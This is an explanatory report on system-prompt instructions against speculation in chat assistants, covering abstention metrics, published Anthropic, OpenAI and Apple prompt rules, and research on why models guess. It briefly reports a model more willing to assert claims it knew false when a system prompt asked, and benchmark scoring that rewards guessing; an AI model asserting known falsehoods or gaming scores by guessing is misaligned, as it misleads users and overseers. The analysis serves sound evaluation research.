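# System prompts against speculation in chat assistants, and whether they are followed

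## System prompts, grounding and how guessing is measured

A system prompt is text that a company places before a conversation with a chat assistant to tell the underlying language model how to behave. Users normally don't see it. Many system prompts include an anti-speculation instruction, such as to state only what the model can support, to keep to the documents provided, or to say "I don't know" rather than guess. Experiments can test whether models follow these instructions, but the results depend partly on what counts as a guess.

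### Who writes the prompt, and what happens to it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each on all the text before it. In a chat assistant, that text starts with the system prompt, followed by the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies.

The provider, the company that trained the model, writes the system prompt for its own app. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a prompt that supplies current information, such as a list of Anthropic's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Changes to that prompt do not affect the API, through which other companies' software sends text to the model. A company that builds a product on the API, called an operator, writes its own instructions, so the same model can be given quite different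 rules in the provider's app and in an airline's help window.

A system prompt differs from a user's message mainly in authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and the company's models should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Anthropic, operators and users as the corresponding parties. If an operator forbids guessing and a user asks for a guess, the model should normally follow the operator.

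Models learn this ranking in training, so it is not guaranteed to hold. OpenAI's *0509 model spec*, an early version of the company's rules, explains that the application assigns a role to each message and that the messages can then reach the model as plain text, with special tokens marking the boundaries. The system prompt and the user's question arrive as parts of one sequence, and no separate mechanism checks the reply against the instruction and blocks violations. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its specification, because training lags behind the document, cannot cover every case and sometimes generalises in unintended ways. The company does add other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement, but a system prompt's instruction about guessing does not activate a tool that detects guesses.

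In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a gate for a model's answers. The model proposes an answer, a second component estimates the probability that it is correct, and the program releases it only if the estimate clears a threshold. Otherwise the user gets "IDK". The estimate can be wrong, but the program applies the rule every time, whereas an instruction in a system prompt only makes some continuations more likely than others.

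People also confuse prompting with training. Training changes the model's parameters and so affects every conversation, whereas a system prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The version that Anthropic later released is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for that model. A one-line instruction against guessing is very short by comparison, and it may also have to counteract training that rewarded guesses.

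### False claims and unsupported claims

An answer can be false, and it can lack support in the documents the model received. Terven and colleagues, following an earlier taxonomy, call the first a factuality error and class the second as a faithfulness error, along with departures from instructions. Either error can occur without the other. If a leaflet misprints a dose, an assistant that repeats the misprint makes only a factuality error, and one that instead gives the right dose from its training makes only a faithfulness error. "Hallucination" covers both kinds when the model presents the claim as fact, which is one reason the word causes so much confusion. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers have measured incorrectness against a source, against real-world facts and against an instruction.

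Unsupported claims became a practical worry with retrieval, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input alongside it. Anthropic offers a version called Citations, which splits the supplied documents into sentences, passes them to the model with the question, and returns an answer with references to particular passages. An answer can still mix information from the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training.

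The mixing is often hard to spot. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers with their errors marked, has a category for "over-specific addition", where the answer gives finer detail than the evidence supports but doesn't invent an event or source. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), most of the 59 audit entries that experts confirmed as hallucinations were near-misses. Of the 59, 42% concerned a numeric threshold and 24% the strength or logic of a recommendation.

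A claim's actual grounding is the support it has in a source or in reliable knowledge, and its stated grounding is the support the assistant says it has. Suppose the only line about battery life in a laptop manual is "Battery life: up to 10 hours". An assistant that replies "Up to 10 hours, according to the manual" states its grounding accurately. If it replies "Up to 10 hours of video, according to the manual", it cites the manual for a detail that isn't there. If it replies "I'm not sure, maybe 10 hours", it understates the support it has. A reader who hasn't seen the manual can't tell which of the first two replies is accurate.

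### Five types of instruction

Anti-speculation instructions vary in what they ask for. The wordings below are invented.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "If you don't know the answer, say 'I don't know'." |
| Source-only | "Answer only from the attached staff handbook." |
| Cite every claim | "Give a source after each factual sentence." |
| Label inferences | "Write 'inference' before anything the documents do not state." |
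| Confidence threshold | "Answer only if you are at least 80% sure." |

Permission to abstain is the mildest instruction. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends it to operators and claims that it can "drastically reduce false information". A sample prompt in the guide also supplies a report and tells the model to admit when the report lacks the necessary information. Permission alone doesn't specify how unsure a model must be before it abstains, so two models can both comply while one abstains at the first doubt and the other only when it has no candidate answer.

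A source-only instruction is stricter, and even a true answer can violate it. If the handbook omits the company's founding year and the model correctly supplies it from training, the model has broken the rule. An evaluation that measures only factual accuracy will count this violation as a success.

Instructions to cite or label affect stated grounding. This can lead evaluators to overestimate adherence, the share of outputs that comply with an instruction, because it is far easier for a program to count citations than to check whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

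A scoring rule used by Terven and colleagues gives the arithmetic behind the threshold type. For a threshold τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining exactly when p exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. They point out that the rule gives an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates p well.

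### One hundred questions

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions. With no instruction, it attempts them all and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. When the operator adds an instruction not to guess, it gets 54 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 36. It could have answered six of those 36 correctly, and would have got the other 30 wrong.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, collects more than a dozen formulas that can help judge whether the instruction worked. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted, here 30 of 36, or 83%. Of the 64 answers the model attempted, 10 were wrong, an error rate of 16%. Those 10 wrong answers make up 22% of the 46 responses that were not correct (10 wrong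 answers plus 36 abstentions). This share measures how readily the model guesses when it fails to produce the right answer.

A third column, for a model that abstains on everything, shows what each figure misses.

| Measure | No instruction | Instructed | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all questions | 60% | 54% | 0% |
| Abstention recall | 0/40 = 0% | 30/40 = 75% | 40/40 = 100% |
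| Abstention precision | undefined | 30/36 = 83% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 40/100 = 40% | 10/64 = 16% | undefined |
| Wrong answers, of all non-correct responses | 40/40 = 100% | 10/46 = 22% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Over-abstention, of answerable questions | 0/60 = 0% | 6/60 = 10% | 60/60 = 100% |

The useless model scores best on recall and on the share of non-correct responses. Precision penalizes it, but a model that abstains once, on a question it can't answer, and guesses on the other 39 gets 100% precision. The error rate among attempted answers favors a model that answers one easy question and declines 99. The instruction looks harmful when judged by plain accuracy, the traditional measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures all of this, and recommend reporting task performance, abstention performance and coverage (the share of questions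 attempted, here 64%) together. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs recall with the over-abstention rate, shown in the last row.

A penalty for wrong answers lets right and wrong answers be combined into a single score. The instruction gave up 6 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one. A penalty that large is probably reasonable for a medical assistant but might not be for a brainstorming tool. If the penalty is high enough, though, the instructed model scores worse than one that never answers. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues at τ = 0.85, its average score over the hundred replies is 0.54 − 0.85 × 0.64, or −0.004, slightly below the 0 it would get for never answering.

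Published benchmarks show the same tension. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models, with a system prompt stating that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-5 at its high setting and Grok 4 tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but wrong answers made up 81% of GPT-5's non-correct responses and 64% of Grok 4's, or roughly 49 and 39 wrong answers per hundred questions. The headline index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The researchers acknowledge this flaw, though the lowest attempt rate of any model was 42%. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.80% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, almost entirely because Gemma abstained less often.

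Those two benchmarks also use "hallucination rate" for different fractions. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all non-correct responses, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026) uses much the same definition. KGHaluBench divides wrong answers by all questions, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026). *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts answers given where the model should have abstained, which in the example means dividing by the 40 questions that called for abstention. The 10 wrong answers in the example give rates of 22%, 10% and 25% under the three definitions. Comparing two hallucination rates therefore requires checking their denominators.

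The example also assumes we know which 60 questions the model can answer. Experimenters have to infer this from behaviour, usually from what the model gets right when it has to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* points out that some wrong answers become right when the question is reworded, and treats knowledge as accessible if any tested condition produces a correct answer. By that standard the model might "know" 65 of the answers, and some of the 30 good abstentions would count as needless. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids the problem by using questions that nobody could answer definitively, such as a request for a dog's dose of a drug in milligrams per kilogram that omits the dog's weight. But noticing a flaw in a question is a different skill from recognising what one doesn't know, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other.

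Studies differ in how they score abstentions and hedged answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that refrains from answering directly as an abstention, including replies with caveats or partial answers. In the stress test of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, a correct abstention had to begin with the word ABSTAIN. Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions treat a reply as not attempted when it disclaims knowledge and then offers two candidate names, one of them correct. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators classed a fabricated claim stated as fact as a hallucination, but an incorrect answer with an expression of doubt as an ordinary error. Under this rule, an instruction that only taught a model to put "I'm not certain, but" before every answer would lower the hallucination count without changing the underlying claims.

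Other language models now do most of this grading, and they make mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. Of the 606 instances flagged for review in the cardiology audit, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were verifier errors. The rest came from conflicts between sources or between guideline versions. When a judge mislabels about one reply in eight, a gap of two or three points between two prompts is weak evidence that they differ, unless the judge's mistakes affect both equally.

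## What deployed assistants are told about facts and guesses

Anthropic's archive of system prompts for the Claude apps is the fullest public record of what a company tells its assistant about guessing. It goes back to July 2024, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks changes to the prompts. Since then, Anthropic has moved from having Claude add a general warning to risky answers towards setting conditions on individual claims, though not in every model's prompt.

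### From a warning to conditions on claims

In July 2024 the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two rules about hallucination. When a question concerned something so obscure that it probably appeared only once or twice on the internet, Claude had to answer and then remind the user that it might hallucinate on such questions. When Claude cited articles, papers or books, it had to add that it had no search tool or database and that the user should double-check the citations.

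Both rules let the model guess. A reply that invented a paper complied fully if it ended with the warning, and a reply with a correct citation needed the same warning. Even complete adherence would have changed only the stated basis for these answers, not the number of false claims in them.

The warning does not appear in the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. Their main rules about facts concern time. Both prompts give the end of January 2025 as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date past which it can't answer reliably, but they differ on how the model should handle later events. Haiku should tell the user that it can't know about them, give its latest information on matters such as who holds an office, and suggest turning on web search. It should neither agree with nor deny claims about events after the cutoff.

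The Sonnet prompt assumes that Claude has a search tool. It tells Claude to search without asking permission, especially about events that either happened or didn't, such as deaths and elections. It also tells Claude to avoid "overconfident claims" about the validity of search results or the lack of them. This covers guesses that the cutoff rule misses, such as concluding from an empty search that an event never took place. If a user asked both models about a politician's rumoured death in June 2025, Haiku should have admitted that it didn't know, and Sonnet should have searched.

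Both prompts also include the result of the November 2024 US presidential election and the date of the inauguration, although the two events fall before the cutoff. Anthropic presumably didn't trust the models to recall them. It also supplied facts in 2026, when it added a notice about export controls to the Claude Opus 5 prompt. The controls had led it to suspend access to two other models that June. These events came after Opus 5's training data ended, and under the notice Claude should confirm them if asked. Willison reads the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers. Supplying a fact gives the model something to base its answer on, which an instruction not to guess can't do, but it helps only with questions that someone at the company foresaw.

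An assistant may also be guessing when it says it can't do something. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic allows the model to say it lacks access to something, such as the user's calendar or files, only after it has searched for a suitable tool and found none. Another rule in the same prompt encourages assumptions. When a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt before asking about them.

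The most explicit rule against guessing in these prompts dates from 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page that gives the prompt in English, tells Claude to flag any web address, ID, specific figure, name or fact it cannot verify, at the point where it states it. If Claude has no real basis for such a detail, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The 2024 warning, by contrast, came at the end of an answer and left the claims intact.

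The word "verify" is too strict if taken literally, though. With web search off, the model has no outside source to check except what the user has supplied, so it would have to flag even well-known facts such as the date of the Battle of Hastings. Anthropic probably means something closer to "isn't sure of".

A newer prompt, the version dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lacks both sentences but keeps the broader rule that Claude should admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls, and suggest a search. Opus 5 is a different model from Fable 5.1 and may have needed the missing sentences less, so their absence doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned the rule. Leaving a rule out of a prompt can reflect confidence in the model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes replacing rules with the model's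 own judgement in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, because firm guidance had been wrong for some requests.

The Opus 5 prompt is stricter than the Fable 5.1 prompt on one subject, over-the-counter medicines for children. Its procedure applies when a user says the medicine is for a child and isn't a health professional asking for work. If the user gives neither age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If it can search, it should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and send the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Requiring a source blocks correct remembered doses along with wrong ones. Anthropic evidently accepts this, since the prompt includes a warning that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler.

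### Prices, motives and short caveats

Some rules in the Fable 5.1 prompt require Claude to say it doesn't know whenever a certain topic comes up, regardless of what it knows. If a user asks how many messages they can send or what Claude costs, Claude should say that it doesn't know and point to Anthropic's support site. The Opus 4.1 prompt from 2025 already had this rule. Claude may have seen price lists in training and may even recall the current price, in which case "I don't know" understates its knowledge.

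The rule is easy to defend as a product decision, because prices change after training ends and a wrong one could start a dispute with a customer. But the reply may mislead a user who takes it as a report of what the model knows, and "I can't give you a reliable price" would have avoided this. It is also unclear which questions the rule covers. It extends to "other product questions related to Claude or Anthropic", yet the same prompt lists products so that Claude can answer questions about them.

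In the part of the prompt about users' wellbeing, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid claims about any individual's mental state, conditions or motivation, and not to speculate about the motives of anyone other than itself unless someone specifically asks. Anthropic's stated reason is that the model depends on the user's account of a situation and can't verify it.

If a user mentions that a friend has cancelled dinner twice, Claude breaks the rule by volunteering that the friend is avoiding them. If the user asks why the friend cancelled, the exception applies, and the rule sets no standard for how much evidence an answer needs. The rule therefore mostly restricts unsolicited speculation. Neighbouring rules are firmer and tell Claude not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't raised, not to invent a psychological cause for someone's disordered eating, which the prompt calls "speculation presented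 as insight", and not to call users by a name inferred from an email address. The Opus 5 prompt from November has no equivalent of the rule on motives.

Under its system prompt, Claude should keep disclaimers short and spend most of the reply on the main answer, which affects how much doubt reaches the user. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) lists this rule among the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, though the Opus 4.7 prompt had a very similar one in April.

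The rule to be brief can conflict with the rule to flag unverified details. If a reply recommends six papers from memory, four of which the model recalls well and two badly, six separate flags would swamp the answer. A single line such as "I haven't checked these references" is brief and arguably satisfies both rules, but it makes the four sound less reliable than they are and the two more reliable. The prompt doesn't rank the two rules. Experiments can test whether requests for short answers increase false claims.

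### Which rules an outsider could check

A tester who sees only the conversation can check some of these rules almost mechanically, but checking the others requires finding out what information the model had or judging what counts as speculation.

| Rule | What a tester could count | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" about message limits and prices | Replies that disclaim knowledge and give the support address | Little, for these two topics |
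| No child's dose from memory (Opus 5) | Replies that give a dose when search is off | Little, if the user supplied no label |
| Neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff | Replies that take a side | Whether the training data covered the event |
| Flag details that Claude can't verify | Details with and without a flag | Which details needed one |
| Say "I don't know" when there is no real basis | Specific answers to questions about invented things | Whether a given answer about a real thing was a guess |
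| No unprompted speculation about motives | Unprompted remarks about motives | Where sympathy ends and speculation begins |
| Keep caveats brief | Share of words spent on caveats | Whether a longer caveat was necessary |

The rule about having no real basis is hard to test because nobody outside the company can inspect the basis. A tester can check it in one case, by making up a paper and asking Claude for its identifier, since any identifier in the reply must be a guess. Real papers are harder to use because a correct identifier might be a lucky guess, while a wrong one might reflect an error that the model learned firmly in training. A model could pass the invented-paper test and still guess about real papers.

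The rules that are easiest to check also require models to know the least about themselves. To follow the price rule, a model has to recognise questions about prices, whereas the rule on unverified details requires it to estimate how accurate its recall is. High adherence to the first rule would be weak evidence of adherence to the second.

### The versions Anthropic doesn't publish

A tester also has to know which system prompt was in use. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats, including every chat with search turned on.

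In 2025, outsiders could read the Sonnet 4.5 rule about search results. Fable 5.1 must have some search instructions too, but no official copy is available outside Anthropic. If a user turns on search and the model overstates what a web page supports, the user can't tell from the published prompt whether it failed to follow a rule or was never given one. Even with search off, the user can't be certain, because the published prompt covers only "some" such chats.

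One partial solution is to run the model through the API with the published text as the system prompt, so the tester knows exactly which instructions the model received. The result would apply to that text and model, but might not hold for the app.

Willison notes that Anthropic also withholds the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tool for office tasks. He concludes that crucial parts of the Fable 5.1 prompt remain unpublished, including guidelines on web search and citation. He bases his account of those parts partly on Fable 5.1's description of its instructions, which could be inaccurate. Anthropic's statement about other versions supports his general conclusion but doesn't confirm the details.

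In *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig counted 16,739 words in an unofficial copy of a 2025 prompt, nearly 80% of them about tools, compared with 2,218 words in the prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini model in ChatGPT. Some of the tool instructions are in effect instructions against speculation. For instance, when a user asks for messages from a colleague mentioned by first name, Claude should not assume that an address it has seen for someone with that name belongs to the right person. It can search and ask the user to confirm.

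Breunig also found repeated reminders not to search for topics that Claude already knew about. The model therefore has to judge its own knowledge before searching, and if it overrates that knowledge, the user gets an answer from memory that a search might have corrected. The copy is unofficial and more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current wording. It still shows that much of how an assistant handles facts may depend on text outside the core prompt.

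### OpenAI, Apple and advice to developers

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, treats uncertainty more systematically than Anthropic's prompts do, but it isn't ChatGPT's system prompt and can't show what ChatGPT receives at the start of a conversation. The early version from May 2024 ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggests "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and phrases such as "I think" when it has one that could well be wrong.

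The ranking does not determine when a model should hedge and when it should abstain. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.6, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.4 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the model has a probability p of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = p − 0.4 on average, and a confident one scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2. The model should therefore abstain when p is below 40%, hedge between 40% and 80%, and answer confidently above 80%.

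If the score for a hedged wrong answer changes to −1.8, the order stays the same, but a hedged answer now scores 2.4p − 1.8 and is never the best choice. The model should abstain when p is below about 67% and answer confidently above that. Two developers could therefore both accept OpenAI's ranking and build assistants that behave quite differently. The Fable 5.1 prompt has the same gap, since it doesn't define the levels of confidence at which "not certain" and "no real basis" begin to apply.

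Apple's best-known instruction, "Do not hallucinate", is much cruder. Testers of a macOS beta found it in August 2024 in a prompt for a feature that drafts email replies, along with an instruction not to make up factual information. The line doesn't tell the model what to do instead, such as whether to leave a blank, ask the user, or write a vague reply when an incoming email asks for a meeting time that the user hasn't supplied. It may still have made invented details somewhat less likely, but finding the prompt doesn't show whether it did.

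Anthropic's guide for developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, recommends specific procedures as well as giving the model permission to say "I don't know". For long documents, it recommends having the model first extract word-for-word quotations and then work from them. It also suggests having the model look for a quotation to support each claim after drafting, and withdraw any claim for which it finds none. A developer's software can automatically check whether a quotation appears in the document, but it can't check a model's own sense of having "no real basis" for a claim. Even when a quotation matches, the model may have misread it. The guide warns that its techniques don't eliminate hallucinations and advises developers to validate critical information.

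### Reading a rule as evidence

*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often exist because somebody once did what they forbid. Breunig similarly describes many lines in the 2025 prompt as "hotfixes", quick repairs to particular faults. Anthropic has confirmed at least one such repair. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that the models had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and could improve in parts of child safety. It said that updates to its chat app's prompt had largely dealt with these issues.

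If that pattern holds, the Fable 5.1 sentence about URLs, IDs and figures probably means that Anthropic had seen the model invent them. But a company may also write a rule because of a lawyer's advice or a general worry, without having seen the model make the mistake. Willison notes that a long new passage against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubts that this was a coincidence.

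A rule's wording alone doesn't show how much it changes the model's answers. Anthropic compared Opus 5 in the chat app with the same model on the API without a system prompt, and found that the app's safety instructions improved its handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Instructions may affect guessing differently, because a model can often recognise a harmful request from its text, while the need to abstain depends on what the model knows.

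A model that readily follows instructions is not necessarily accurate, either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, was more willing than recent Claude models to follow, in some circumstances, system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. To obey such a prompt, a model only has to repeat what the operator wants, but it can't obey "rather than guessing" unless it notices that it is about to guess. Measuring the effect of the "rather than guessing" sentence would require running Fable 5.1 on the same questions with and without it, then counting both the false claims and the correct answers it prevented.

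## Why a model may guess when told not to

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, and "I don't know" would have satisfied the instruction. One explanation for such failures concerns how developers train and score models, and another concerns what happens inside a model just before it replies.

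### Guesses from error-free text

Before training a model to act as an assistant, a company pretrains it to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training document is true.

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Take an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the model as a judge by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a lower limit:

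error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A pretrained model that misjudges 10% of such statements should therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them.

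Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in the text.

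*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which the 2025 proof extends. The framework has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof improves on this by separating valid statements from errors, but it simplifies its result by assuming that the training text has no errors.

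The limit doesn't make guessing inevitable for a finished assistant. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The limit allows this because δ becomes large when the model's output no longer resembles the text it learned from. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. Later training could therefore remove the guesses, and the second half of the theory is meant to explain why it hasn't removed all of them.

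### Scores that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a reply that contains false claims.

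They propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. (The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues is this one multiplied by 1 − t, so it has the same break-even point.)

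At a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, and the later journal version has 3.

An operator who tells a model not to guess wants it to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold greater than zero, but doesn't say what that threshold is. The model's developers may have spent months improving its score on tests where the threshold is zero, so the model does best by answering however unsure it is.

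*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, adds an experiment on how scoring affects whether a method for reducing errors looks worthwhile. The researchers gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. It reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the method at every penalty for wrong answers that the researchers tried. Without it, all four models guessed enough to score below zero at the two highest penalties, even though the rule was stated. For the test with no penalty, the researchers replaced the method with a prompt that picks the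 better of two answers, so that result is less impressive than it seems.

This shows that accuracy scores can make a useful repair look bad, but not that any company dropped a repair for that reason. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers in effect optimise test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they don't trace a particular model's guessing to such a choice. The scoring also can't be the whole explanation, because developers who compete on the same leaderboards have produced very different models. On AA-Omniscience, one model attempted only 42% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted about 88%.

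Later work also suggests that changing the score may not be enough. Terven and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They deducted points for wrong answers and ran four variants three times each, but the changes they tested brought no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so a company with far more computing power might get better results. But rewarding a model for abstaining at the right time helps only if the model can tell when to abstain.

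### The margin between answering and abstaining

The second explanation starts from evidence that models can often tell, at least roughly, whether they can answer a question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one, the unanswerable questions have no known answer, as with unsolved research problems. In another, they look reasonable, but the accompanying passage doesn't answer them. In the third, answering requires combining several documents, and the benchmark's creators removed one of them.

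Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know", and counted all others as the start of an answer. They then took the difference between the two highest scores:

margin = score of the strongest answer token − score of the strongest abstention token

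A positive margin means the model favours answering. In one example, an unanswerable question gave a margin of +3.25. The scale is logarithmic, so the most likely answer token was about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstention token. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as answers but ended as abstentions.

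The study measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean over all models and benchmarks was 0.811, which means the margin ranked about four in five such pairs correctly on average. The range was 0.640 to 0.913.

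Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. The models made the opposite mistake about as often, favouring abstention on 29% of the answerable questions.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms the information at each position. Each head and sublayer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the token scores. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore split the margin into contributions from individual heads and sublayers.

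The researchers gave each selected component a gate that could scale its output by a factor between 0 and 1. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open, or open despite the pressure to close, made up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

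Components that promote answering tended to sit in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. Support for answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model correctly abstained. The later components then reduced the margin in favor of answering, but often not by enough to make the model abstain. On this account, the model has a usable signal that it should abstain, but the signal arrives late and is too weak.

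The early components evidently help to tell the two kinds of question apart, as well as pushing towards answers. Removing them lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average and flipped 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering, but only 3.4% the other way. If they only pushed towards answers, removing them should have produced more abstentions. The labels are also rough, since the procedure can class a component as promoting abstention even when it pushes towards an answer on every question.

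Some of the "unsupported" answers also look defensible. In one passage, many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question was whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B's answer was that Labour's had not. This answer counted as a failure to abstain, though most readers would probably take it as correcting the question.

Nguyen and colleagues don't print the prompt they used, and they report no comparison between prompts, which is the study's largest gap on anti-speculation instructions. The study shows how models decide under one set of instructions, but not whether "don't guess" strengthens the late components, weakens the early ones or does something else. It also covers only questions that nobody can answer or that the supplied documents don't answer. It leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as DeepSeek's guesses about the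 birthday.

Earlier work comes closer to that case. Nguyen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, that found mechanisms inside models for recognising entities such as people. These mechanisms involve features, or patterns of internal activity, that respond to whether the model has learned about the entity. When the features misfire, the model can hallucinate. This could easily happen when a name is familiar but the particular fact isn't. For example, a model's training data might include a good deal about a researcher's papers but nothing about his birthday. An instruction to answer "if you know" would then depend on the same faulty recognition.

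### If an instruction only shifts the margin

The simplest guess is that an anti-speculation instruction lowers every margin by the same amount, which makes abstention more likely in every case. The consequences below are inferred from the published figures, and no one has tested them on prompts in this form.

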